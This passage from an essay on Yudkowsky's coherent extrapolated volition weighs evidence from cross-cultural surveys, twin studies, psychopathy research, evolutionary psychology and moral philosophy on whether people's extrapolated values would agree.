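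Worldwide, the strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more people over fewer, and the young over the old. Respondents were 49 percentage points more likely to spare young characters than old ones. Their own age, sex, education, income, politics and religion influenced their choices somewhat, but none of these divided them into groups with opposite preferences.

The 130 countries with at least 100 respondents fell into three broad clusters. The preference for the young was much weaker in a mostly Asian and Middle Eastern cluster that included Japan and Saudi Arabia. In a cluster of Latin American countries, France and some places with French influence, people had a weaker preference for humans over pets and a stronger one for women. People in more unequal countries were more inclined to spare high-status characters.

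These differences are mostly of degree, but they could still determine whether a car hits two old people or one child. The sample also may not represent any population well, because people chose to visit the site, needed internet access, and were disproportionately young, male and well educated. The poorest and least connected people, who might differ most from these respondents, are largely missing.

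### Nations that grew further apart

In 2024 Joshua Conrad Jackson and Dan Medvedev used the World Values Survey to test whether national values had become more alike. The data covered 406,185 people in 76 countries between 1981 and 2022, and the countries' average answers had moved further apart on 27 of the 40 questions compared. If present differences came mainly from isolation, national values should have become more alike through trade, travel and the internet.

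The gaps between countries grew most on questions about personal freedom and obedience. The spread increased by 141% on whether homosexuality is justifiable, 61% on euthanasia, and 42% on the importance of teaching children obedience. Between the first and latest surveys, the share of people who named obedience as an important quality in a child fell from 39% to 18% in Australia and rose from 32% to 49% in Pakistan.

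Countries' values can also move apart while changing in the same direction. On a scale from 0 to 1, acceptance of homosexuality rose from 0.49 to 0.74 in Canada between about 2000 and 2020, and from 0.29 to 0.44 in Hong Kong, where average incomes followed a similar path. The gap between them grew by half. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, a 2025 report on 25,422 people in 90 societies, also describes a common trend alongside lasting differences.

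Jackson and Medvedev attribute most of the divergence to rich Western countries moving away from the rest of the world. Countries in the same region became more alike. The trend toward divergence was small, and it slowed. In the 33 countries with data for all three decades, values moved further apart between the 1990s and the 2000s, but not between the 2000s and the 2010s. Forty questions can't cover everything people care about, and the survey contains many on which Western opinion has changed quickly.

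So growing contact between countries was not enough to bring their values together between 1981 and 2022. This is some evidence against expecting agreement simply because people have "grown up farther together". But conditions in those decades were very different from what Yudkowsky had in mind, since nobody had removed people's errors or asked which influences they would want to follow.

### Differences within countries

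National averages don't show how much people in the same country disagree. Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities*, used three sets of surveys to examine how much values differ across countries and how much people within a country share them. The sets covered 41,968 students and teachers in 67 countries, 42,359 people in 19 European countries, and 84,887 people in 62 countries. In all three, they found more consensus than disagreement about value priorities across countries. People everywhere rated values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence as important, and agreed closely about them. Only conformity values varied as one would expect if each country had its own shared culture.

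A rough calculation from a separate analysis of the World Values Survey puts about 89% of the variation in values and attitudes within countries. In that analysis, the average gap between two countries was 0.39 standard deviations across 22 measures. If country averages follow a normal curve, the average gap between two of them is about 1.13 times their standard deviation, which must therefore be about 0.35. Squaring this gives a variance of 0.12 between countries, compared with 1 within them, so differences between countries make up 0.12/1.12, or about 11%, of the total. Some of the remaining 89% is measurement error, because people answer carelessly or would answer differently on another day. Similarly, Vas Taras, Piers Steel and Bradley Kirkman combined 558 studies in 2016 and estimated that about 80% of the variation in cultural values lies within countries.

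The share may have changed over time. Greenfield (2013) doubts that Fischer and Schwartz would have got the same result a few decades earlier. She argues that cities, formal education and the internet have made people within each country more varied and countries more alike. This does not fit well with Jackson and Medvedev's results, which show countries moving apart and no general rise in disagreement within them. But their data begin in 1981, after some of the changes Greenfield describes had begun.

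Much of the variation in values lies within countries, which has mixed implications for the argument from shared minds. It counts against the idea that a culture gives everyone who grows up in it a common set of values. But it also means that an AI could not find agreement simply by extrapolating each country separately, because most of the disagreement would remain.

### The case for stressing similarity

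The way psychologists report differences may exaggerate them. Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018) note in *A New Way to Look at the Data* that over 90% of published findings in psychology are statistically significant differences. With large samples, even a tiny difference can be significant. They proposed also reporting how much two groups' answers overlap. The figure of 0.39 in the calculation above comes from their paper.

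Yemenis trust science about half a standard deviation more than Americans do. This is a medium-sized difference by psychologists' usual standards, yet the two groups' answers overlap by 80%. When Hanel and colleagues showed people bar charts of a difference this size, the viewers guessed an overlap of only 65%.

The team then compared 86,272 people from 60 countries on values, moral attitudes, trust and politics, grouping them by country, religion, income, education, age and sex. The average overlap between groups was 93% across all groupings and 84% between countries. Two groups were more different than alike on both of the team's measures in only 274 of 41,821 comparisons, and all 274 were between countries.

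The exceptions involve some contentious subjects. The overlap between the most distant countries fell to 6% on whether abortion, homosexuality and similar personal or sexual matters are justifiable. The median answer on a scale from 1 to 10 was 1.1 in Pakistan and 7.1 in the Netherlands. Rwanda and Sweden overlapped by 28% on domestic violence, although most Rwandans also leaned toward calling it unjustifiable.

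Two countries' values can overlap completely even when many of their people disagree. If half the people in each country want to ban abortion and half want to allow it, the overlap is 100%, but two people picked at random, from the same country or from different ones, will disagree half the time. Overlap also shrinks when we look at many values together. If two countries differed by 0.39 standard deviations on each of 22 unrelated questions, they would overlap by about 84% on each question but only about 36% on the whole set. Answers to real questions are related, so the exact figure would be different.

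Hanel and colleagues therefore give good reasons not to treat nations as having fundamentally different values. But to judge whether extrapolated volitions would cohere, we need to compare individuals, and two groups can have almost the same mix of values even when the people within each group disagree deeply.

### What twin studies measure

Much of the variation between individuals is associated with differences in their genes. Researchers usually estimate heritability, the genetic share of a population's differences, by comparing identical twins, who have virtually the same genes, with fraternal twins, who share on average half of the genes that vary between people. Both kinds normally grow up in the same home, so if identical twins resemble each other more, the simplest explanation is their greater genetic similarity.

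Suppose that identical twins' scores for some value correlate at 0.5 and fraternal twins' scores at 0.3. Let A be the contribution of genes and C that of the shared home. Then A + C = 0.5 for identical twins and ½A + C = 0.3 for fraternal twins. Subtracting the second equation from the first gives ½A = 0.2, so the heritability, A, is 0.4. The shared home contributes 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1. The remaining 0.5 comes from experiences that twins don't share and from measurement error.

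The method assumes that parents and others do not treat identical twins more alike than fraternal twins in ways that affect the trait. If they do, the formula overstates the effect of genes. The method also assumes that couples do not choose each other for the trait. Spouses often have similar politics, which makes fraternal twins genetically more alike than the formula assumes, so it understates the effect of genes.

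A heritability of 0.4 means that genetic differences account for 40% of the variation in a trait among the people studied, not that 40% of any one person's values come from their genes. We can't infer from it why two populations differ, or how fast values can change. Attitudes to homosexuality have changed greatly in many countries within a generation, too quickly for genetic change to be the cause, but genes could still affect who is more accepting than their neighbours at any given time.

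The same numbers show how much people can differ even if they share genes and a home. With a correlation of 0.5, identical twins still differ on average by about 71% as much as two strangers do. Measurement error accounts for some of this difference. But if the rest is real, a shared mental design is unlikely to produce identical values, since even a shared genome and upbringing do not.

### Twin results on values and politics

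In 1992, Lauren Keller, Thomas Bouchard and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about 40% of the variation in what people value in a job, such as achievement, comfort or status. The twins they studied had grown up apart, so a shared home couldn't explain their similarities, but there were only 23 identical and 20 fraternal pairs. In 1990, Niels Waller and colleagues had estimated about 50% for religious interests, attitudes and values. In a 2020 review of twin research, Louise Twito and Ariel Knafo-Noam concluded that genes and experiences that siblings don't share matter more to people's values than the family home does.

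The evidence on politics is stronger. In 2014 Peter Hatemi and colleagues combined nine studies of more than 12,000 pairs of twins in five democracies, spanning four decades. They found genetic influence on political attitudes in every period and population, and with every measure except a question that used the words "left" and "right". Earlier studies had put the heritability of social and political attitudes between 30% and 60%. The team also searched the genome for individual variants associated with ideology, but found none that met the usual statistical standard. They concluded that thousands of variants probably have tiny effects. This fits the view that people share a mental design with variable settings, and does not support the idea that liberals and conservatives have different designs.

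The influence of genes on political attitudes seems to change with age. In earlier work, Hatemi and colleagues found that the family environment explained much of the similarity between twins' political attitudes in childhood and adolescence. Genetic influence became substantial only in early adulthood, when people had left their parents' home.

The attitudes people report in a questionnaire might not affect what they do. In 2007 Björn Wallace, David Cesarini and colleagues had Swedish twins play the ultimatum game for real money. They estimated that genes accounted for more than 40% of the variation in which offers people refused, and that the shared home had very little effect. This is compatible with the results from the 15 small-scale societies, where customs and economic life explained much of the variation, because Henrich and colleagues were comparing societies, while the Swedish team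 was comparing people who live under similar customs. A society's customs could set the typical response while genes influence who departs from it.

The results on moral foundations are less consistent. According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt and his colleagues, people's moral judgements rest on a few innate concerns, originally five: care, fairness, loyalty, authority and purity. In 2017 Kevin Smith, Hatemi and colleagues found little evidence that differences in the strength of these concerns are heritable. They also found that people's scores changed considerably over time. But in 2023 Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates studied 2,020 twins and estimated a heritability of 49% for a broad concern with individuals (care and fairness) and 66% for a broad concern with the group (loyalty, authority and purity).

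Their methods probably explain part of the conflict. Zakharin and Bates estimated the heritability of factors underlying people's answers, which removes much of the measurement error. If half the variation in a set of scores is error, a heritability of 20% for the scores becomes 40% for the concern behind them. But this adjustment depends on the statistical model being right, so the higher figures are not yet settled.

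### Why selection has not removed the differences

Selection normally removes variation, so it is puzzling that heritable differences last. Lars Penke, Jaap Denissen and Geoffrey Miller (2007) compared three explanations in *The Evolutionary Genetics of Personality*.

The differences might be neutral, meaning that they had no effect on reproduction. Penke and colleagues think this unlikely for personality, because personality affects health, friendships and mating, among other things. Alternatively, harmful mutations might appear about as fast as selection removes them. This is most plausible for traits that depend on very many genes, since a mutation in any of them can do harm. Penke and colleagues think this explains differences in intelligence. For personality, they prefer balancing selection, in which different levels of a trait do best in different circumstances. For example, a bold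 person may do well when food is scarce and exploring helps, but badly when predators are common. If conditions keep changing, neither boldness nor caution replaces the other.

Which explanation is correct matters for extrapolation. If a lack of pity came from harmful mutations, one could call it damage, and the claim of psychological unity already allows exceptions for damage. But if balancing selection has kept some people tougher and others more tender, neither type is a damaged version of the other. Penke and colleagues wrote about personality and intelligence, so their conclusions may not apply to moral values, which are related to personality but distinct from it.

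### Heritability and theories of learned values

Shard theory, which the AI researchers Quintin Pope and Alex Turner helped to develop, holds that the genome supplies fairly simple rewards, such as the pleasure of sugar, and that the brain learns more complex values from experience with them. In *The heritability of human values* (2022), Miller objected that this conflicts with decades of twin research. If experience builds our values, he argued, children who grow up together should resemble each other largely because of their shared home, and genes should matter much less than they do.

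Twin studies are evidence against the theory that children have no innate leanings and get their values from parents and teachers. But heritability does not show that genes specify values directly. Genes might affect how rewarding a person finds company, novelty or risk, and two people could then learn different values from similar experiences. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes argued along these lines in 2023, saying that adults keep learning and tend to settle into ways of living that suit their innate drives, so much of their parents' training fades. If so, adult values could be both learned and heritable.

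Genes may give people somewhat different values from the start, if Miller is right, or somewhat different rewards from which different values grow, if Byrnes is right. Either way, some disagreements have a source other than misinformation. Defending Premise 3 would require a reason to think that these genetic differences affect only minor tastes or how people pursue shared ends.

### Psychopathy and the pill

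The hardest case is a person who does not care about others at all. Psychopathy combines callousness, shallow emotion and a lack of guilt with manipulative and often impulsive behaviour. In 2021 Ana Sanz-García and colleagues combined surveys of the general adult population and estimated that 4.5% of people have it, though the estimate fell to 1.2% with the strictest standard measure. Its traits are substantially heritable. In a 2005 study of seven-year-old twins in Britain, Essi Viding and colleagues estimated that genes accounted for about two-thirds of the difference between extremely callous and unemotional children and other children.

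Psychopaths mostly seem to know moral rules. In 2010 Maaike Cima, Franca Tonnaer and Marc Hauser found that offenders with psychopathy judged moral dilemmas much as other people did, and concluded that psychopaths know right from wrong but don't care. Later work has found some differences in judgement, particularly among psychopaths with little anxiety, who are more willing to approve of harming one person to save others. But teaching psychopaths more facts about suffering would not obviously give them a reason to prevent it.

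In *Moral Error and Moral Disagreement*, Yudkowsky proposes testing whether a fully informed psychopath would choose to take a pill that made them able to care about other people. If they would, he thinks they still share a moral frame of reference with everyone else. He says he would take the pill himself if he learned that his own ability to care was damaged. But he concedes that some psychopaths might refuse it however much they knew, and his account gives no further argument that ought to move those who did.

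His own willingness to take the pill is weak evidence about what a psychopath would do, because he already thinks caring is valuable and a psychopath would have to decide without that motive. Out of self-interest, a psychopath might take the pill to stay out of prison or to have closer friendships, or might refuse it because a conscience would get in the way. Taking it to stay out of prison would show only that caring was useful to them, so the test would need to include the reason for the choice as well as the choice itself.

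Some evidence suggests that psychopaths do not entirely lack the capacity to care. In 2013 Harma Meffert and colleagues showed offenders with psychopathy films of hands touching or hurting each other. Brain areas that normally respond to other people's feelings were less active in the offenders than in other men. Most of this difference disappeared when the researchers asked them to try to feel what the people in the films felt. So some psychopaths may be able to imagine fairly accurately what the pill would offer. But a person can respond to someone's pain when asked to without wanting to relieve it, and the experiment did not test whether the offenders wanted to change.

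Yudkowsky's readers raised a reverse version of the test. One asked about non-psychopaths who would choose to become psychopaths if they could. Another thought that many would, at least if it had few social consequences. A commenter, Jadagul, who said that his highest goal was his own happiness, found the question difficult. He knew that he might be perfectly happy afterwards but thought that the resulting person would no longer be him, and a psychopath could refuse Yudkowsky's pill for the same reason.

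Another commenter objected to treating psychopaths as defective and everyone else as normal, and asked whether Yudkowsky would also tell a gay man that he would take a pill to change his orientation if he were fully informed. The cases differ because a lack of concern for others often leads to harm. That gives other people a reason to want the psychopath to change, but it doesn't show that the psychopath would want to. In 2006 John Edens and colleagues found that psychopathic traits vary by degree, with no clear gap between psychopaths and other offenders, which makes it even harder to say whether psychopathy is a defect or only a difference. A slightly callous person might also decline a pill that would make them as compassionate as a saint, and so might most people who consider themselves kind.

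## Why the same mental machinery can produce different ends

According to Premise 3, people with the same mental machinery have the same ultimate ends. But as the example of the something maximizers showed, a machine's output depends on its input as well as its design. If people's ends come from a shared design acting on their individual histories, two people with different histories will share an end only if the design produces it from both histories. Almost any childhood, for example, leaves people wanting to avoid pain. People are less likely to share ends that concern particular people, depend on local conditions, or involve things they have to learn about.

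### The kings who both wanted Milan

In the 1520s, King Francis I of France and the Emperor Charles V went to war over Milan. Immanuel Kant, in *The Critique of Practical Reason* (1788), retells a joke in which Francis declares that he wants exactly what his brother Charles wants. Kant was criticising philosophers who thought that everyone's desire for happiness could supply a moral law for everyone. He objected that each person wants their own happiness, and that although these wishes may happen to coincide, if everyone made this desire their rule, the result would be "the extreme opposite of harmony".

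The kings, Francis and Charles, have the same end if it is described as "to rule Milan myself". But "myself" refers to a different man in each case, so they want different worlds, one in which Francis rules Milan and one in which Charles does. A psychologist who compared ends described in this self-referring way would report perfect agreement, but an AI acting on them could bring about only one of the two worlds.

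Natural selection tends to produce self-referring ends, such as the welfare of one's own child. A gene that makes parents feed their own children helps copies of itself, because each child has an even chance of carrying it. A gene that made parents feed all children equally would help competing versions of the gene about as much. Genes can't specify in advance who a parent's child will be, so the mechanism relies on cues. A ewe learns the smell of her lamb within a few hours of its birth, lets that lamb suckle, and butts other lambs away. All ewes have the same mechanism, but each becomes attached to a different lamb. Human parents use more cues than smell and often care about other people's children too, but two mothers with identical instincts would still each save her own child first.

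These ends conflict only when there isn't enough for both children. If both can have food, medicine and a good school, both mothers get what they want. A very capable AI might make many such goods plentiful, but it couldn't make both children top of the class.

### Rivalry for status

If we rank ten people from 1 to 10, nobody can move up without pushing somebody else down, however rich or talented they all become. In 2015 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues reviewed the research on status, meaning the respect and admiration of others, and concluded that the desire for it is a fundamental human motive. If they are right, the desire for status is a universal motive that directly sets people against one another.

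Some people would give up wealth for rank. In 1998 Sara Solnick and David Hemenway asked staff and students at Harvard's School of Public Health to choose between earning $50,000 while others earned $25,000, and earning $100,000 while others earned $200,000. Prices were the same either way. About half chose the lower income that put them ahead. The choice was hypothetical, and people cared much less about rank in some things, such as the length of their holidays.

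People can gain status in different groups. A chess player and a gardener can each be respected in their own club, so a society with many clubs can satisfy more people than one with a single hierarchy. People may also care less about rank than about being treated with respect, which everyone can have at once. Extrapolation might further weaken the desire for status, since people in Schwartz and Bardi's surveys rated power as their least important guiding principle. But someone who doesn't want power may still want to be the best violinist in the country, and see nothing shameful in that.

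### Rules that protect every child

People with conflicting ends can still agree on general rules. In the 2004 paper, Yudkowsky imagines a man called Dennis who thinks it only fair that he should own the world. Yudkowsky asks readers whether they want him to listen to Dennis, and warns that he will delete their own names from any advice before reading it. Readers therefore can't recommend themselves and have to recommend a policy. Two rival parents in this position couldn't ask for special treatment for their own children, but both could ask for all children to be protected. Kant similarly says that I can turn my wish for my own happiness into a law only if I include the happiness of others.

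The rule about deleting names applies to people who advise the programmers. The AI would extrapolate volitions with the names still in them, so any agreement has to come from what parents want for their own children. Suppose each of 1,000 parents most wants special protection for their own child. Each wish has one supporter and may have 999 opponents. But protection for every child is everyone's second choice, and all 1,000 prefer it to no protection at all. The AI would therefore find a great deal of coherence about keeping children safe, though none about whose child to favour.

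Such rules also leave people free to pursue different ends. When Yudkowsky described a world he thought would be pleasant to live in, he suggested that humanity's volition should choose a set of background rules small enough for anyone to learn, and leave the details of people's lives alone. Under such rules, each parent could keep helping their own child.

People can still propose rules that favour themselves without naming themselves. A nobleman can propose that nobles should rule, and a believer can propose that everyone should obey the true religion. Some people would support such a rule even if it harmed them. In 1963 the philosopher R. M. Hare discussed a Nazi so committed to his ideal that he would accept his own death if he turned out to be Jewish. This man's wish doesn't refer to himself, yet it conflicts with almost everyone else's. General rules therefore help much more with rivalry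 between people who want similar things for themselves than with disagreement about what the world should be like.

### Evoked culture

People can also differ because they live in different conditions. Tooby and Cosmides imagine that aliens replace everyone on Earth with identical juke boxes, each of which has thousands of songs and selects one according to the place, date and time. All the juke boxes in Rio play one song, and all those in Beijing play another. If someone moves a juke box from Rio to Beijing, it seems to adopt the local custom, although it has learned nothing from the juke boxes around it. Tooby and Cosmides call differences "evoked culture" when they arise from a universal mechanism responding to local conditions.

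The same mental machinery may produce different attitudes to sharing food. If a hunter brings home a large animal on three days out of ten, a family that depends on that hunter alone will go a whole week without fresh meat about once every twelve weeks, since 0.7⁷ is about 0.08. If ten such hunters pool their kills, they will all come home with nothing on only about 3% of days. Sharing makes sense when success depends so much on luck. Gathering plants depends more on effort, and sharing plants widely would let idle people live off hard-working ones. In the 1980s the anthropologists Hillard Kaplan and Kim Hill found that the Aché of Paraguay shared meat throughout the band but shared gathered food less widely. Both practices could come from one rule, roughly "share what depends on luck and keep what depends on effort". A society of hunters would then look more generous than a society of gatherers,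 even if their psychology was the same.

Modern attitudes to welfare may depend on a similar rule. In 2014 the political scientists Lene Aarøe and Michael Bang Petersen compared Denmark with the United States, where the welfare state is much less generous. Americans were more likely to assume that people on welfare were lazy, and Danes were more likely to assume they were unlucky. But when the researchers used two sentences to describe a recipient as either wanting or not wanting to work, Danes and Americans gave nearly the same answers about whether he should receive benefits. Their apparent difference in values was mostly a difference in what they assumed about strangers.

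Evoked differences therefore threaten premise 3 the least. If the ultimate end is the whole conditional rule, hunters and gatherers share that end, and the differences between them would reverse if their food supplies were swapped. An AI could let each group follow the rule in its own conditions. It would face a harder choice if it had to decide which conditions everyone should live in.

The juke box analogy is too simple, however, as Tooby and Cosmides themselves said. The cognitive scientists Nettle and Heintz, in *Studying culture from an evolutionary psychological perspective*, list three things it leaves out. First, experience changes the mental mechanisms themselves. Learning to read, for example, puts brain circuits for recognising objects to a new use. Second, people respond to one another, often with conflicting interests and unequal power, so nobody could predict the outcome by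 studying one mind alone. Third, whatever a community settles on becomes part of the next generation's environment, as when a new institution changes people's incentives. A juke box moved back to Rio would play Rio's song again, but someone who grew up in Beijing and returns to Rio at forty may not think and act like people who grew up in Rio.

### Hume's rivers

The idea that one human nature can produce opposite customs is much older than evolutionary psychology. In David Hume's *A Dialogue* (1751), a traveller called Palamedes describes a country named Fourli, where everyone admires Alcheic, a man who married his sister, killed his own child, joined assassins in stabbing a friend who had once saved his life, and hanged himself when his health failed. The narrator says that no civilised people could approve of such a man. Palamedes then reveals that Alcheic is an ancient Athenian under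 another name, with a few deeds borrowed from other Greeks and from the Roman who helped to kill Caesar. The narrator responds by describing the French as an Athenian might see them, as people who kill their friends over a joke and shut some of their children away for life so that another can inherit everything.

Palamedes concludes that morality rests mainly on fashion, custom and law. The narrator answers that the Rhine flows north and the Rhône south because the ground slopes differently, though both rise in the same mountains and are pulled by the same gravity. He then tries to trace the opposed customs back to common principles. The Athenian father says he exposed his baby because he loved it and thought death a smaller evil than the poverty it would inherit. Defenders of duelling say it makes people polite. Nations at war value courage more than gentler virtues because they need it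 more. In Hume's view, people everywhere praise qualities only because they are useful or agreeable to the person who has them or to others.

Some of these cases fit premise 3 well. The Athenian father wants what most parents want, and he would presumably have kept the baby if he had been rich. But Hume explains French manners differently. He says that the French give up some of the good of faithful marriage for easy company between men and women, and that both goods are real but hard to combine. He also admits that custom can give the mind an early leaning towards some kinds of good over others, and that chance strongly influences what a nation admires. A Frenchman and a Spaniard who weigh the same two goods differently may have no mistaken belief to correct.

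Hume's image of the rivers therefore supports less agreement than he wanted. Gravity explains both courses, but one river ends in the North Sea and the other in the Mediterranean, and neither course is a mistake. Hume adds that "sounder reasoning and a larger experience" can correct wrong conclusions, but this is a separate claim, close to premise 4, and it doesn't follow from the uniform principles.

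Palamedes ends with a harder comparison, between the Greek philosopher Diogenes and the French mathematician and religious writer Blaise Pascal. Diogenes tried to need nobody, mocked religion and hardened himself so that he would never suffer. Pascal tried never to forget his dependence on God, and by Hume's account chose suffering for its own sake. People admired both men and held them up as models. The narrator replies that an experiment which works in air may fail in a vacuum. When religion or philosophy takes people away from ordinary life, he says, the natural principles of the mind no longer work regularly. This protects his theory of common morality, but it creates a problem for CEV, because extrapolation would give people far more knowledge and time to think than anyone has in ordinary life, which may put them in something like Hume's vacuum.

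### Learning a language and learning a morality

Language is the clearest example of a universal capacity with different products. Any healthy baby can learn any language. A child of Japanese parents who grows up among Portuguese speakers will speak Portuguese as well as the neighbours do. In 1984 Janet Werker and Richard Tees reported that babies in English-speaking homes could tell certain Hindi consonants apart at six to eight months, but that most could no longer do so by their first birthday. Adults find such distinctions hard to relearn. So the shared capacity itself creates differences, by adjusting each child to the local language in ways that are hard to undo.

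Some moral differences are like differences between languages. The English "dog" and the French "chien" mean the same animal, and a bow in one country may express the same respect as a handshake in another. Such customs are different means to a common end, so moralities that differ only in this way may conflict less than they seem to. But children also learn whom to respect, what counts as an insult, and whether an insult is worth killing or dying over. If two families have each learned that they must avenge their dead, understanding each other's customs won't reconcile them.

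There is good evidence that children everywhere learn local standards in much the same way. In 2020 the psychologist Bailey House and colleagues, including Henrich, compared how people shared rewards in eight societies. Adults' choices followed what others in their society considered right. Children in all eight societies became more responsive to new rules at similar ages, in middle childhood, and their sharing began to differ between societies around then. A common way of learning norms seems to have produced the differences. The experiments can't show whether the children had acquired a new ultimate end or only wanted people's approval.

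The anthropologist Robert Boyd, the biologist Peter Richerson and Henrich explain why humans would have evolved to learn so much from others. No one could work out alone how to make a kayak and survive an Arctic winter. Inuit can do both because each generation has copied and slightly improved the previous generation's methods, often without knowing why every step is necessary. On this account, natural selection favoured people who copied the majority, or copied successful or admired people, before they understood what they were copying.

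Someone who copies in this way will pick up other people's ends along with their techniques. Henrich's example is chilli, which contains a chemical that deters mammals by causing pain. Children in many countries learn to enjoy it because the people around them do. Boyd and Richerson suggest that the desire for small families, which natural selection is unlikely to have favoured directly, spread in a similar way. People with long educations and demanding careers tend to have fewer children, and others who admired their success copied their family size as well.

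Nettle and Heintz doubt that people copy so uncritically. They think humans learn from others through many general abilities, such as guessing what others intend, rather than through a special mechanism for social learning. People also judge whether a claim is plausible and whether the speaker is competent and honest. If so, a shared psychology filters what each generation accepts, and values depend less on who was nearby. But this filter probably works better for factual claims than for values, because a listener can check whether a plant is poisonous more easily than whether honour matters more than a long life.

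### What genes can specify

In 2022 Alex Turner gave a reason to think that most human values have to be learned. Genes can connect the taste of sugar to pleasure, because they also build the tongue and the nerves that carry the signal. But they can't connect anything directly to the idea of death or justice, because a brain forms such ideas only after years of experience, in patterns of connections that no gene can locate in advance. A programmer would have the same difficulty attaching a reward to a neural network's concept of a dog before training the network.

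Shard theory describes how people could learn what to value. A baby happens to drink some juice, and the sugar triggers an innate reward. The brain strengthens the thoughts and movements that came just before the reward. After enough repetitions, the child wants juice and makes plans to get it. Two children with identical reward systems could therefore come to value different things because they had different experiences.

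Other animals show the limits of Turner's argument. Newly hatched chicks approach objects shaped roughly like the head and neck of a hen, although they have never seen one. Genes can therefore supply a crude template without locating a learned idea. Experience then fills in the details, which is why the goslings that the biologist Konrad Lorenz raised followed him instead of a goose. Turner's argument is therefore more convincing against precise innate ends about abstract subjects than against rough innate ones.

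Steven Byrnes gives a more detailed account of how innate drives and learned ideas fit together in a series of essays begun in 2022. He divides the brain into two systems. The "learning subsystem" includes the cortex and, by his estimate, makes up about 96% of the brain's volume. It starts without useful knowledge and builds a model of the world. The "steering subsystem", mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives and simple detectors, such as one for faces. The learning subsystem learns to predict how the steering subsystem will react, and an idea that reliably predicts pleasure or fear becomes attractive or frightening in its own right.

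In late 2025 Byrnes applied this division to social motives. He proposed an innate drive that makes a person feel good when someone they like is happy and bad when that person suffers. Toward someone they see as an enemy, the feelings reverse, so the enemy's suffering feels good. He thinks a related drive makes people enjoy the approval of those they admire, which leads them to adopt the values of the people around them. Both drives are hypotheses, and nobody has yet traced the circuits behind them. But if Byrnes is right, soldiers on opposite sides of a war could have the same social drives and each be pleased by the other's defeat. A monk and a duellist could also share a wish for admiration, which the monk satisfies through humility and the duellist through violence.

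Byrnes' account also suggests that such ends might change without any new drive, since someone who stops regarding a group as enemies will feel differently about their pain. Whether extrapolation would have this effect depends on what made them enemies. Better information would end hostility based on a false rumour, but it might not end hostility that comes from a real conflict over land.

The experiences that shape people's ends also overlap. Nearly every child depends on adults, gets hurt, makes friends and loses things. If people learn ends from rewards and experience, these common experiences should produce some common ends, such as attachment to particular people. Learned ends are most likely to differ where people's lives do, for instance in religion, politics, and ideas about whom to trust.

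### Whether love adds up

Yudkowsky's answer to conflicts between people's wishes is that love adds up while hatreds cancel out. He compares wishes like those of Gandhi and Martin Luther King to the photons in a laser, any number of which can share the same state and reinforce one another. He likens hatreds to electrons, no two of which can occupy the same state.

Suppose each person in a city of a million gives their own welfare a weight of 1,000 and every other resident's welfare a weight of 0.01. If an AI simply added up these weights, each resident's welfare would get 1,000 from that resident and about 10,000 from everyone else combined. Goodwill too faint to notice in daily life would outweigh self-interest by ten to one. Unlike Kant's two kings, even mostly selfish people could therefore have strongly coherent volitions about one another's basic welfare.

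Faint ill will also adds up. Suppose that 900,000 of the residents slightly dislike a minority of 100,000, and give each member's welfare a weight of −0.01. Each minority member then gets −9,000 from the majority, 1,000 from themselves and about 1,000 from the rest of the minority, for a total of −7,000. Hatreds cancel out when the two sides are evenly matched, but when most people look down on the same small group, their wishes cohere. Adding up love and hatred does not protect the minority in this case, but CEV has some protection from other sources, since many people may wish they were less prejudiced, and Yudkowsky's rules give weight to a strong objection from a minority.

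Benevolent wishes can also conflict. Suppose Diogenes and Pascal both love the same pupil. Diogenes wants him to be independent and free of superstition, and Pascal wants him to know his dependence on God. Each would regard the other's success as a disaster for the pupil. They couldn't agree to spare him hardship either, since both thought hardship could do a person good. Yudkowsky's imaginary al-Qaeda programmers are a political version of this case. They are "nice people, by their lights", and they want a bright future for humankind in which Islam spreads to the stars, but they would also subordinate women to men. Loving humankind more in this way would not bring their wishes closer to those of people who want women to be free.

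Gandhi and King had different ideas of a good society. In 1909 Gandhi attacked railways, modern medicine and machinery, and he hoped that India would return to simple village life. In 1967 King called for a guaranteed income, so that everyone could share in the wealth of a modern economy. An AI that combined their wishes would find them united against violence and racial oppression, but perhaps with little agreement about what kind of society to build. The wishes of loving people seem to combine best when they face a danger that every idea of the good condemns.

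A different kind of benevolence could avoid the problem. If Diogenes and Pascal both wanted the pupil to have whatever he would choose after enough thought, they would want the same thing for him. Yudkowsky says he places a high value on people getting what they want, though he would refuse to help with some wishes. This attitude can do a lot to make volitions cohere, but only if some people also want things for other reasons. If everyone wanted only what others wanted, they would be like the married couple in a satirical poem Kant quotes, who agree about everything as they head for ruin because each wants whatever the other wants. And if the pupil wants to rule Milan, deferring to him brings back the original conflict.

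### Limits on what people can learn to want

People may be able to learn many different ends, but not every possible end. In the late 1980s Michael Cook and Susan Mineka showed films of terrified monkeys to laboratory-raised monkeys that had never seen a live snake and weren't initially afraid of snakes. The laboratory monkeys learned to fear snakes from the films, but they did not learn to fear flowers when the films were edited so that flowers seemed to cause the terror. Common drives might similarly make some human values easy to acquire and others nearly impossible.

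Small preferences of this kind could have large effects over many generations. Nettle and Heintz note that every person who passes on a tradition reshapes it slightly. Over time, traditions tend towards forms that suit human minds, so languages become learnable, tunes singable and moral systems acceptable. They also say that the strength of this effect varies, so nearly every society will arrive at the same result in some matters, while in others psychology sets few limits and the outcome depends mostly on history.

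David Wong describes such limits for morality in *Natural Moralities* (2006). He thinks moralities are human inventions that allow people to cooperate and help each person order conflicting motives into a worthwhile life. Human nature restricts which ones can succeed. A morality that forbade special concern for family would demand more than most people could give, because people care most about themselves and those close to them. A morality also has to require people to return good for good, since cooperation fails when some people only take. Wong adds that people must be able to accept their morality without relying on falsehoods, which counts against a caste system that depends on false beliefs about the people at the bottom.

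Wong thinks more than one morality can be true within these limits. A tradition that puts relationships and community first, such as Confucianism, can satisfy them, and so can one that puts individual rights first. Each protects something that the other partly gives up. A person who understands both may lose confidence that their own tradition ranks these values in the only reasonable way, which Wong calls moral ambivalence. He says that such disagreements never disappear, so any adequate morality must also value getting along with people who hold a different morality. That value would help volitions cohere on how to live with disagreement even if they never cohered on how to rank community and rights.

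The limits might weaken in the circumstances CEV is meant for. A society that forbids its members to have children, or gives them no reason to help one another, has practical trouble sustaining itself. The Shakers, a celibate American sect, had several thousand members in the mid-nineteenth century and have almost none today. They declined because they had too few children and recruits, which doesn't show that any Shaker would have given up celibacy after further thought. If a very capable AI provided food, defence and care for everyone, ways of life that cannot now sustain themselves might last as long as anyone wanted them.

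## Whether knowledge and reflection would remove disagreement

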